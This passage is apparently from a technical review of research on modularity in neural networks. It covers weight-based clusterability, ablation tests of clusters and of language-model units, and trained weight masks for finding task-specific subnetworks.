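Networks that memorized random data were about as clusterable as networks that learned to read digits, although people hope that a clusterable network has divided its task into parts. To test whether clustering needs a meaningful task, the researchers trained networks on images of random pixels with random labels. This data has no categories or regularities to discover, so a network can only fit it by memorizing each image. The networks that managed this had an n-cut of 8.75, against 9.15 for their shuffled copies.

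In the 2020 version, clustering appeared when a network had fitted its data and then had to keep fitting it with a tenth of the weights, whatever the data was. Networks trained on 60,000 random images could not memorize the labels, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their copies (an n-cut of 2.09 against 2.08 with four groups). With 3,000 random images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels, and after pruning each had a lower n-cut than all its copies. Their average of 1.88 matched that of networks trained to recognise clothing. Before pruning, the networks that memorized were no more clusterable than untrained ones.

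This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to label the clusters, because they may not have functions that can be named. It is less serious for judging whether the clusters are isolated from each other. A network could memorize some images with one group of neurons and the rest with another, and those groups would be separate even though nobody could describe what each one does.

Training networks on a mixture of two datasets also did not make them more clusterable than training on either dataset alone. Filan and colleagues combined MNIST with a dataset called LINES, in one version putting both kinds of image in every class and in another giving each dataset five classes of its own.

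They had slightly more success with pairs of images shown side by side, where the network had to classify both. Classifying one image requires no information from the other, so the task should favour two separate groups of neurons. The control pairs showed the same thing twice. Networks trained on real pairs had higher relative clusterability than the controls, but not higher absolute clusterability. In convolutional networks, which received the two images as separate colour channels, both scores were somewhat higher. One of the researchers wrote to the Alignment Newsletter that its summary had made these results sound more conclusive than they were.

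### The case for ignoring the data

The 2020 paper scores the weights instead of observing the network's behaviour because the weights do not depend on any particular set of inputs. Correlations between neurons change with the images used to measure them, and a test set may miss a part that matters only on rare inputs. Researchers can also analyse the weights before deciding which behaviours to look for.

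Filan's doctoral thesis, *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* (2024), which includes the 2021 work, connects weight clustering to the idea that a network may work like a computer program with many steps. Much interpretability research looks for features, the human-readable properties of an input that a network represents. If a network works like a program, a researcher would look for its subroutines. This approach requires parts independent enough to understand one at a time, and clustering the weights is a way to find candidates that takes little compute.

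Filan also writes that modularity is useful for understanding a network only if it has functional relevance, and that not all the groups found by clustering were important or coherent when tested. On this view, n-cut suggests which groups of neurons to study further, and other experiments have to establish what they do.

A weights-only measure can be misleading because weights alone don't determine what signals pass through a network. Each neuron also adds a constant, called a bias, before applying its activation function, and the graph leaves biases out. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights of 2 and −0.5 and a bias of −10, and the neurons feeding it have activations between 0 and 4. Its sum is at most 8 − 10 = −2, so its activation is always 0. The neuron has no effect on the output, but its edges still count in full towards the n-cut. Connections from a corner pixel of MNIST that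 is black in every image also count in full.

Strong edges to silent neurons can make two separate groups look connected, or make a loose collection of neurons look like a tight group. Rescaling a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can also change the n-cut without changing the function the network computes.

### Counting modules from the eigenvalues

Filan and colleagues had to choose the number of groups in advance, but the eigenvalues of the Laplacian can suggest it. If a graph consists of four connected pieces with no edges between them, exactly four eigenvalues are 0. If a few weak edges then connect all four pieces, three of those eigenvalues rise slightly above 0. The two triangles have eigenvalues of 0, 0.20, 1.17, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.63. The largest jump comes after the second, which correctly indicates two modules.

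Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used this method on networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Unlike Filan and colleagues, they analyse one layer at a time and link two neurons in the same layer according to how similar their incoming weights are. They first take the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights and scale them to unit length. Two neurons that rely on the same inputs get a strong edge even though no weight connects them.

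The networks had to compute four unrelated functions, each of a single input, so a modular solution would have four separate channels. Neither ordinary training nor training with random noise of constant size added to the activations produced this solution. When the noise grew with the activation, four eigenvalues settled near 0 and the rest near 1.

Qian and colleagues also checked whether the count follows the structure of the task. They trained with a penalty that mimics this noise, on a task that mixed two of the four inputs before applying the functions. The first layer had three modules, because the two mixed inputs had to meet there, and the later layers had four. When the mixing came after the functions, the first three layers had four modules and the channels merged only in the last layer. This is better evidence than a low n-cut on MNIST, because the researchers knew the right number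 of modules beforehand and the eigenvalues matched it in each layer.

The method still has weaknesses. Some penalties that the researchers tried left neurons permanently inactive or removed most of the weights, which made the eigenvalues unstable. This problem is related to the one with broken-off fragments. Any list of eigenvalues also has a largest jump, even when none of them is close to 0, so the size of the jump matters as much as its position. A clean division into four is also much easier to find in a layer of 32 neurons built for a four-part task than in a network whose sub-tasks are unknown.

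### Language models

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, adapted the spectral clustering of Filan and colleagues to single layers. They clustered the input and output neurons of one weight matrix together and measured the share of squared weight that stayed inside the groups. For two groups in a network trained on CIFAR-10, the share was about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. A second version, which grouped weights by whether training adjusted them in the same direction, did a little better but still left the groups heavily entangled. They reported similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model.

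Even this modest figure is probably too high, because the 0.6 comes from a search for a good division and the 0.5 does not. Golechha and colleagues concluded that ordinary training does not produce modules, and then trained networks, including a language model, to have them.

A layer-by-layer score misses groups that span several layers, and in language models those groups may be the important ones. Almost all current language models are transformers, in which most components connect only indirectly, through a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output to it for later components to read. To build a graph of the whole model from its weights, a researcher must first work out how strongly one component's output feeds another's input.

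Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does this for seven models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-6.9B. If W is the matrix through which one component writes to the stream and R the matrix through which another reads from it, the strength of their connection is

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where the double bars stand for the overall size of a matrix. C is close to 1 when the writer puts its output in the directions the reader is most sensitive to, and 0 when the reader can't detect it at all. If the two sets of directions were oriented at random, C² would average exactly 1/d, where d is the length of the stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small. This baseline is a formula, so it needs no shuffled copies.

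Wang's graph of GPT-2 small covers the model's 144 attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Of 28,512 possible links, 1,051 were far stronger than typical links of the same type between heads the same number of layers apart. A search related to maximizing Q, rather than to n-cut, divided the heads into five communities, and the division was stable across ten random seeds. Each community spanned at least eight of the model's 12 layers.

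One community of 30 heads contained all five of GPT-2's known induction heads, which allow a model to continue a sequence it has seen earlier in the text. Fixing the output of all 30 heads at its average removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy a repeated sequence, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets of heads matched in number and layer. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%. Clustering by weights therefore identified heads that contribute to copying but that the usual behavioural test had missed. Wang tested this community because its function was already known, and the result is no evidence that the other four communities have functions of their own.

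Wang also offers some evidence on the objection that weights show only which signals are possible. GPT-2 small has 140,927 pairs of neurons in which the direction one writes to and the direction the other reads from have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.2, against 14 expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of the most strongly linked pairs, with a similarity of at least 0.5, had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. Strongly linked neurons therefore tend to have related activity, although a correlation of 0.31 is low enough that many links may carry little signal. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, avoid this objection by linking neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that repeatedly influence the same predictions, but building this graph requires running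 the model on ten million prompts.

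## Ablating clusters to see whether they do separate jobs

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) removed clusters like these from image classifiers and recorded the damage, to test whether the clusters had specific functions.

### Importance and coherence

Studying each cluster by hand takes too long for a network with many clusters, so Hod and colleagues measured two properties that a cluster with its own job should have. They started from an idealized modular network, in which a separate group of neurons performs each sub-task and every sub-task is necessary. Removing any group from such a network should lower its accuracy, a property they call importance. The neurons in a group should also respond to the same features of the input, which they call coherence.

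They found the clusters by spectral clustering, using 16 clusters for small networks and 32 for networks trained on ImageNet. They built some graphs from the weights, as in the n-cut work, and others from activations, linking two neurons according to how strongly their activations correlated across many images. They then split each cluster by layer and tested each piece separately, because early and late layers represent different things.

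A cluster's importance was the drop in the network's test accuracy when every weight into or out of the cluster was set to zero. If accuracy fell from 98% to 93%, the cluster's importance was 5 percentage points.

They scored coherence in three ways. The class range is the accuracy drop for the worst-hit class minus the drop for the least affected class. If removing a cluster lowers accuracy by 30 points on images of a 3, by 1 point on images of a 7, and by something in between on every other digit, the range is 29. For the visualization score, they adjusted an image by computer to excite the cluster as strongly as possible, then measured the response. The score is high if a single image can excite most of the cluster's neurons at once. The third score is how confidently the network assigned this image to one class.

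A test with a known answer suggests that clusters can be coherent in this sense. Hod and colleagues trained networks on images of two squeezed digits side by side to output the last digit of the digits' sum. Almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one half of the image, and more sharply than random groups did.

### Nineteen random groups

A five-point drop means little by itself, because removing many neurons hurts performance more than removing a few, and some layers are more sensitive than others. Hod and colleagues therefore compared each cluster with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They summarized the comparisons with two numbers, which can support opposite conclusions.

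The Fisher statistic uses only ranks. A cluster that does more damage than all 19 random groups gets p = 0.025, the next rank gets 0.075, and so on down to 0.975 for a cluster that does the least damage. The statistic is the average of −ln p over all n clusters in the network:

F = −(1/n) × sum of ln p

If the clusters are no different from random groups, F averages 0.98. A top-ranked cluster counts as 3.69 in the average, a middling one as about 0.7, and a bottom-ranked one as 0.03, so a few unusually important clusters can raise F a lot, while many unimportant ones barely lower it.

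The effect measure compares the damage from removing a cluster, x, with the average damage from removing its 19 random groups, μ. Each cluster scores 2x / (x + μ), and the effect measure is the average of these scores. A cluster scores 1 if removing it does as much damage as removing a random group does on average, 1.33 if it does twice as much, and 0 if it does none.

Suppose that half the clusters in a network each do three times as much damage when ablated as a random group and outrank all 19 random groups, while the other half do no damage and rank last. F is 1.86, well above chance, because some clusters are very important. The effect measure is 0.75 because the typical cluster matters less than a random group.

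The effect measure is also biased downwards. Suppose that ablating half of all groups, clustered or random, does no damage and ablating the rest does twice the average damage. The clusters are then no different from the random groups, but the effect measure is 0.67 instead of 1, because a cluster scores 1.33 if ablating it does twice the average damage and 0 if it does none. A value below 1 therefore doesn't prove that ablating clusters does less damage on average than ablating random groups.

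### The split verdict

These results are for clusters that Hod and colleagues found from the weights of the whole network. VGG and ResNet are families of deep convolutional networks. An F above 0.98 and an effect above 1 are each evidence for specialization.

| Network and data | Importance, F | Importance, effect | Class range, F | Class range, effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
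| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 2.12 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 1.13 | 0.96 |

Every network had more clusters of high importance than chance would produce. But in three of the five networks the effect measure was below 1, so the typical cluster was not especially important. This was clearest in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, where some clusters were unusually important (F = 1.50) but the typical one mattered less than a random group (an effect of 0.68).

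In VGG-16, by contrast, the clusters were the most important of all, with an effect of 1.21, or roughly one and a half times the damage of removing a random group. But the class-range statistic was only 0.49, so removing a cluster affected the classes more evenly than removing random neurons did. These clusters seem to compute things that every class needs, rather than detect particular classes such as dogs or cars.

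The CIFAR-10 network is the only one in the table with a class-range statistic significantly above chance, and its effect of 0.41 means that only a few clusters served particular classes. Hod and colleagues still count a high F with a low effect as a positive result, because the method has found some specialized clusters. That is reasonable for what they describe as a screening tool, but such a result is weak evidence that the whole partition divides the network into parts that do separate jobs.

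Clusters looked more coherent when the measure did not use class labels. Visualization scores were significantly above chance in most networks, with an F of 1.72 for VGG-16. But the difference was small, since VGG-16's effect of 1.04 means an image could excite a cluster only about 9% more strongly than a random group.

Hod and colleagues expected clusters based on weights to do worse than clusters based on activations, since the weights contain no information about what happens when the network runs. They found no clear difference. On importance, the weight-based clusters had the higher F in four of the five networks above. The main exception was the visualization score on CIFAR-10, where activation-based clusters got 2.34 and weight-based clusters got 1.46. This is not surprising, because neurons that tend to be active together are easy to excite with one image.

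Clusters could also score well because they contain near-copies of the same neuron. Clustering will probably group such neurons together, and the cluster will be coherent and perhaps important without carrying out any interesting sub-task. To check this, Hod and colleagues trained VGG networks on CIFAR-10 without dropout or a penalty on large weights, because both encourage copies. The importance effect rose from 0.68 to 1.03 and F fell from 1.50 to 1.27, still above chance, so redundancy is probably not the whole explanation. The paper reports the same check for the visualization measures, but the numbers for the new networks are identical to those from the ablation test, apparently because of a copying error.

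### How ablation misleads

Ablating a large group of units can do a lot of damage whatever those units do. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested units that language models use for grammar. Ablating the top 0.5% of them lowered performance on a grammar test by 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. Ablating the top 5% lowered it by 15.17%, compared with 12.72% for random units. Most of the damage from ablating the larger set therefore came from removing so many units, but without the random comparison that set would look more important than the smaller one.

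Groups in early layers also look important because every later layer depends on them. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that ablating early layers of a language model had large effects on its output, even though those layers contributed almost nothing to it directly. To control for this effect of depth, Hod and colleagues drew their random groups from the same layer as the cluster.

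Ablating random groups of neurons only partly controls for the damage caused by setting activations to an unfamiliar value of zero. If the neurons in a cluster usually have large activations, zeroing them is a bigger change than zeroing a random group.

Zeroing part of a language model can even help it predict the next word. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) zeroed an attention head that was adding to the score of the correct next word, and on some text the score went up. This happens because the model normalizes the residual stream, dividing it by a measure of its overall size, before choosing a word. If removing the head makes the stream smaller, the model divides by a smaller number, and everything that remains counts for more.

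The opposite problem is self-repair, which can hide a part's importance. McGrath and colleagues ablated single attention layers in a language model with 7 billion weights while it recalled facts, replacing each layer's output with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often increased its contribution. Later feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the model's preferred word, also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. This happened even though the model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected teaches models to cope with missing parts.

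Rushing and Nanda found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama. They compared how much a head added directly to the correct word's score with how much that score fell when they ablated the head. If the head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

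A backup taking over is only one possible mechanism for this repair. Normalization accounts for perhaps 30% of it. Another part comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head adds. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.

If image classifiers behave in the same way, Hod and colleagues' importance scores are too low for some clusters. They removed one layer's piece of a cluster at a time, so the pieces in other layers could compensate.

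### Why importance needs a task that survives

Suppose a network classifies digits, and all ten are equally common. Removing cluster A lowers accuracy by 20 points on every digit. Removing cluster B lowers accuracy by 100 points on 3s and 8s and doesn't affect the other digits. Both clusters have an importance of 20 points, the drop in overall accuracy, but only B could be specialized. A might do something the network needs for every digit, much as every program on a computer needs the power supply.

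An importance score can't separate these cases because it measures performance only on the overall task. To show that a cluster is specialized, a researcher needs at least a second task that the network can still do after the cluster is removed, and preferably a double dissociation. Of the measures in Hod and colleagues' study, the class range comes closest to this because it compares damage across classes, but it also gave their weakest result.

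Classes may not be the right sub-tasks, however. A cluster that detects fur would help the network recognize cats, dogs and bears, so it might have a modest class range despite having a clear job. Hod and colleagues did not know what sub-tasks their networks used, so they could not choose a second task that should survive the ablation.

### Looking for a language network in language models

Recent ablation studies of language models usually start with a task instead of a clustering. Researchers find the units that respond to the task or contribute to it, ablate them, and test the model on that task and others. The natural choices of task come from neuroscience, where different sets of brain regions are known to handle language, demanding reasoning, and thinking about other people's minds.

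AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, borrowed a method that neuroscientists use to find language regions in the brain. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, then selected the units that were most active for the sentences relative to the lists. In ten models, they ablated between 0.125% and 1% of all units and compared the effect with that of ablating three random sets of the same size. Ablating even 0.125% lowered scores on three language tests by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for random units. With 1% ablated, models could no longer finish the phrase "The quick brown fox", while models that lost random units finished it as usual.

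The ablation is strong evidence that the language units are important to the model, but weaker evidence that they are specialized for language. AlKhamissi and colleagues drew the random units from anywhere in the model, whereas the language units were concentrated in certain layers, so the control doesn't match for depth. They also acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the question in any task posed in words. Every verbal task therefore fails, and the ablation can't distinguish damage to a language module from a general breakdown.

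When they used the same approach on other abilities, they found units specialized for reasoning in only three of the ten models and units specialized for understanding other minds in only four. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) then tested 16 models with up to 90 billion weights and added a control group of units with low activation. Ablating these sometimes did more damage than ablating the units the method had selected. Ablating units selected for mathematics often hurt performance on questions about other minds more than ablating the units selected for those questions. These results suggest that how strongly a unit responds to a task is a poor guide to whether the task needs it.

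Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test, covering 46 tasks in four domains and six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They selected neurons by their effect on the model's choice of answer. Each test item comes in two versions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two versions by how strongly the model's choice of answer depends on that activation. This approximates the effect of swapping the neuron's activation between the versions, without a separate run for each neuron.

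They then ablated the top 0.1% of neurons for one task while the model did a different task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average if the two tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 points if they did not.

| Domain | Its neurons ablated, its other tasks | Its neurons ablated, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons ablated, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
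| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The numbers are drops in accuracy, in points. Each domain's neurons serve as a control for the others, and the last two columns together test for a double dissociation. Language clearly shows one, and reasoning is preserved when the language neurons are ablated, unlike in AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment. For social reasoning, the differences were not statistically significant.

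These results are limited evidence about removing a capability, because the size of the drop depends heavily on the method. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value on the other version of the question, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When they instead replaced each activation with the neuron's average in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models, the drop within physical reasoning shrank from 14.9 points to 1.8. The gap between domains remained, but deleting these neurons would leave most of the ability in place.

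How specific the damage is to a domain also depends on how many neurons are ablated. In the same model, ablating the top 0.05% of neurons did 13 times as much damage within a domain as outside it. Ablating the top 5% lowered accuracy by 43 points within the domain and 17 points outside it, a ratio of only 2.6.

Tasks in the same domain also have mostly different important neurons. On average, two such tasks shared 12.9% of the neurons that either one used. If each task has 2,000 neurons, about 460 are in both sets. Tasks in different domains would share roughly 120, compared with two if the sets were random. So some neurons are specialized, while others serve many domains.

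Han and colleagues also ran the overlap analysis on GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones. It separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning from each other. They take this as evidence that shared vocabulary within a domain doesn't explain the result. GPT-2 is a limited control, since a model that gives the same answer to both versions of a question has little reasoning for the method to find, but separate checks on the similarity of the prompts supported the same conclusion.

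*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) tested 17 models for a double dissociation between neurons selective for Chinese and neurons selective for English, and found only half of one in most of them. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese significantly more than English in every model, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. The sum of the two differences was still positive in all 17. This sum can hide a missing half, because a large effect for Chinese can make it positive even if ablating the English neurons has no selective effect. The result also depended on how the researchers measured each neuron's importance.

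Ablating a part tests whether a task needs it, but not whether that part alone can do the task. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested both by looking for circuits, which are small sets of components and connections that still perform a task when everything else is ablated. They compared circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as grammar, with circuits for five tasks that use language to reason or recall facts.

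Hanna and colleagues found that circuits for different grammatical tasks shared few parts, so there was no unified language network as measured by overlap. But when they ran one task on another task's circuit, circuits for grammatical tasks did better on other grammatical tasks than on reasoning or recall, and the reverse was true of circuits for reasoning and recall. Two circuits can therefore do similar work even if a comparison of their parts would count them as separate modules.

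## Finding functional modules with trained weight masks

An ablation study starts from a part of the network that researchers have already picked by clustering the weights or ranking the neurons. Researchers can also start from a task and search for the weights required for it. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) did this in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* with a weight mask, a learned on/off choice for every weight in a trained network. They define a module as the subset of weights that performs a chosen sub-task.

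### How mask training works

The researchers train a network on a full task, such as both adding and multiplying, and freeze its weights. They then choose a target task, for example addition alone, and train a mask on it. Every weight gets an adjustable number l, which sets the probability of keeping that weight:

p = σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

All weights start with p = 0.9. At each training step, the method draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, for each weight and computes

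s = σ( l − ln(ln U₁ / ln U₂) )

It keeps the weight if s is above 0.5 and otherwise sets it to zero. For example, l = 2.2 gives p = 0.9. If U₁ = 0.5 and U₂ = 0.2, then s = 0.95 and the weight stays. If U₁ = 0.01 and U₂ = 0.9, then s = 0.17 and the weight is set to zero. Over many draws of U₁ and U₂, the weight stays 90% of the time.

This formula is called the Gumbel-sigmoid. It is smooth in l, so training can calculate how a small change in l would change s. Rounding s to 0 or 1 would make this impossible, because a tiny change in s almost never changes the rounded value. The method therefore uses the straight-through estimator, which runs the network with the rounded value but adjusts l as if the network had used s.

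A mask that kept every weight would usually do the target task well, so the training also penalizes keeping weights. It adds α times the sum of all the l values to the error, which pushes every l down at the same rate. The task error counteracts this push only for weights that the target task needs. After training, the method keeps the weights with p above 0.5 and drops the rest. Most probabilities finish close to 0 or 1, so the cut-off matters little.

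The masks are binary so that they can only keep or remove the network's existing weights. If a mask could multiply each weight by any number, training it would amount to retraining the weights, and could build an adder that the network never had.

Csordás and colleagues mask weights instead of neurons because they think neurons mainly carry signals, while the weights do the computing. A weight mask can therefore separate two functions that share a neuron.

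### Comparing two masks

Given a mask for each of two tasks, researchers can measure how much the masks overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) divides the same overlap by the size of the smaller mask. If task A needs 100 weights, task B needs 400, and B's weights include all of A's, the IoU is 0.25 and the IoMin is 1. A low IoU can therefore mean that one task needs only a small part of the weights the other uses.

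IoU can also measure the overlap between circuits. Hanna and colleagues compared the connections in language-model circuits for different tasks and found a median IoU of 0.11, at which two circuits of equal size would share about a fifth of their connections. The median for pairs of grammatical tasks was only slightly higher, at 0.15.

Nobody knows how much overlap a good solution should have, so Csordás and colleagues rely mainly on accuracy. They apply the mask for task A and test the network on both tasks. They also invert the mask, which deletes the weights it kept. If those weights serve only A, the remaining network should fail at A and still do B. The test is informative only when the two tasks use separate weights, because inverting A's mask also deletes any weights A shares with B.

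They used these tests to look for two properties. Specialization means that a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse means that it uses the same weights whenever it performs the same function. A program that calls one multiplication routine from ten places has both properties, while a program that contains ten copies of the routine has specialization without reuse.

### Sharing follows the wiring

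To test specialization, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the result. Both operations used the same input and output neurons, and an extra input specified which to perform. This setup encourages the operations to share weights, so any separation would come from the difference between them.

The masks overlapped most in the input and output layers and less in the hidden layers. Multiplication used 3.8 times more weights than addition, so the IoU would have been low even if multiplication had used every addition weight. In the feedforward network, where signals run only from input to output, deleting the addition weights reduced accuracy to 13% on addition and 69% on multiplication. Deleting the multiplication weights reduced accuracy to 20% on addition and 17% on multiplication. Only the first deletion mainly impaired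 its own operation, which is half of a double dissociation. In an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, deleting either set severely impaired both operations.

The test of reuse reversed this setup by having the network compute the same function twice, a + b and c + d, with separate input and output neurons for each pair of numbers. An efficient network would route both pairs through one adder. Chance accuracy is 1%.

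| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Pair 1's | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | Pair 2's | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | Pair 1's | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | Pair 2's | 99% | 2% |

The networks had learned addition twice, once for each pair of numbers. The researchers ran the feedforward network separately for each pair, and an LSTM that received one pair at a time gave similar results, so the duplication was not caused by having to compute both sums at once.

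They also checked that mask training can detect sharing. After training the feedforward network, they copied the input and output weights of one pair over those of the other, so that the hidden layers processed both pairs identically. The masks then overlapped almost completely in the hidden layers.

A harder test of reuse was permuted MNIST, a series of tasks that each scramble the pixels of the digit images in a different fixed way. A network could learn a new first layer for each task to undo the scrambling and reuse all the later layers. The researchers trained one network on 11 such tasks in turn, with a fresh first layer each time, and froze the weights that each finished task used. Tasks shared less than 20% of their weights while the network had free capacity, although nearly complete sharing was possible. Sharing rose only when the free weights ran out, or when the researchers initialized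 the new masks to strongly favor old weights.

Csordás and colleagues conclude from these results that sharing depends more on whether two tasks use the same inputs and outputs than on whether they perform the same function. They tentatively suggest that this is because reuse requires routing. To send c and d to the adder that handles a and b, the network has to deliver them in the same format, and ordinary weights have to do this while also transforming the data.

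*Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* (Shi, Ouyang and Qian, 2026) reports results that fit this reading. A small network computed five formulas, such as a + b, ab and a(a + b), from shared inputs, with separate outputs for each. The early layers stayed shared and the later ones specialized. Shi and colleagues zeroed each weight separately instead of training a mask, measured the effect on each formula, and kept roughly the quarter of weights with the largest effects.

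The later layers specialized more clearly when the network's original training penalized the total size of the weights. On a scale that rises as a weight's importance concentrates on one formula, the last hidden layer scored 0.28 without the penalty and 0.88 with a strong one. Without the penalty, the selected weights also did not fully preserve the formula they were supposed to compute. Shi and colleagues reconnected the extracted parts to compute a combined formula without retraining. This shows that researchers can reuse the parts, but not that the network does so itself.

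### Commands, equations and image classes

Csordás and colleagues also used masks to test whether networks solve problems by general rules. One of their tests used SCAN, a set of commands such as "jump twice" that a network must translate into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". Earlier researchers had found that networks fail on combinations missing from their training data. One possible reason is that the network learned the right rules but had no evidence that they applied to a new word.

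To rule this out as the only reason, the researchers trained networks on all kinds of combinations, then trained masks on a restricted set in which "jump" appeared only by itself. If the network used general rules, the weights needed for the restricted set should also handle "jump twice". But accuracy on such commands fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask had removed almost half the output weights for the action "JUMP". The masked networks still did better than networks trained only on the restricted set.

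This is good evidence that the network did not have a single rule for producing "JUMP". It is weaker evidence about the rest of the network, because the penalty removes any weight that the restricted set doesn't use, including weights that connect an otherwise general rule to one particular word. On school mathematics problems, masks trained on easy problems also did worse on hard ones of the same type.

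For image classifiers, the researchers trained a mask on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and compared it with a mask trained on all ten. They did not mask the output layer, so for the missing class, training could remove only the weights that detect its features. Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. The other classes were hardly affected. When the airplane weights were removed, the network often classified airplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three tend to appear against a blue background.

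Removing dropout from the small network made these losses smaller, so the network with dropout relied more on class-specific weights. Filan and colleagues had also found that dropout made networks more clusterable, so in this case dropout increased modularity by both a structural and a functional measure.

### How a mask can mislead

Training a mask can produce a subnetwork that performs a function the full network never performed. Before Csordás and colleagues published their method, other researchers had shown that training a mask is enough to find useful subnetworks in a network with random weights. With millions of weights to choose from, some combination will approximate almost any simple function. A masked network that adds well therefore doesn't prove that the full network adds the same way, or that it adds at all.

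Csordás and colleagues tested for this by masking only half of a network's layers. If the mask had assembled a new operation, the masked layers should not work with the unmasked ones. In almost every case, accuracy dropped only a little. The exception was the largest feedforward network on the double-addition task, where masking the early layers reduced accuracy much more. The researchers suspected that this network contained several parallel pathways and that the mask had cut some of them in half.

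The size penalty, α, can also change the result. If α is too low, the masks keep weights that the task doesn't need, and two tasks appear to share more than they do. If it is too high, the masks lose weights that the task needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task, raising the penalty until accuracy starts to drop, and then lowering it until accuracy recovers to, for example, 95% of the original. They found that small errors in α made little difference. Two masks trained for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes had an average IoU of 93%, so randomness in mask training was not a serious problem either.

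Networks too small for their tasks share more weights among them, so differences in sharing between networks of different sizes may mostly reflect differences in spare capacity.

Redundancy is harder to deal with. If a network has three copies of an adder, the penalty favours keeping one and dropping the other two, which makes the remaining copy look like the network's only module for addition.

Something similar seems to have happened in the double-addition experiment. Deleting pair 1's weights in every layer also deletes the connections from pair 1's inputs, so the network's failure on pair 1 is partly trivial. The researchers therefore repeated the test on the hidden layers alone, keeping only the input and output weights that a mask for the full task had selected. In the feedforward network, accuracy fell to 7% on pair 1 and 62% on pair 2. But when they kept the input and output layers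 intact, accuracy stayed around 90% on both pairs, so the network could still add pair 1 without the deleted hidden weights.

The hidden-layer weights that the mask selected were sufficient for the task but not necessary. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the network contains an ensemble of subnetworks, each able to solve the problem, but they leave the exact cause open.

### Masks on untrained networks as a control

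Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, addressed the objection about random networks with a direct control. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images. In one version, three images showed a shape both inside another shape and touching it, and the fourth broke this rule. A network could solve this with separate parts for "inside" and "touching", or by learning the combination as a whole.

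Lepori and colleagues trained a mask for each half of the rule. They tested the weights each mask selected on images that broke only the "inside" half and on images that broke only the "touching" half, then deleted those weights from the full network and repeated both tests. If the network has a separate "inside" part, that part should pass the first test and fail the second, and the network without it should do the opposite. ResNet50 mostly showed this pattern, as did BERT-Small, a small language model given similar puzzles about grammar. BERT-Small showed it more reliably when it had been pretrained on ordinary text.

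They then trained masks with the same settings on untrained copies of the networks. These masks also produced subnetworks that could do one half of the rule and not the other, so passing that test is very weak evidence of modularity. In the deletion test, by contrast, untrained ResNet50s without the masked weights performed at chance on everything. In untrained BERT-Small, deleting the weights for one half of the rule often hurt the other half instead.

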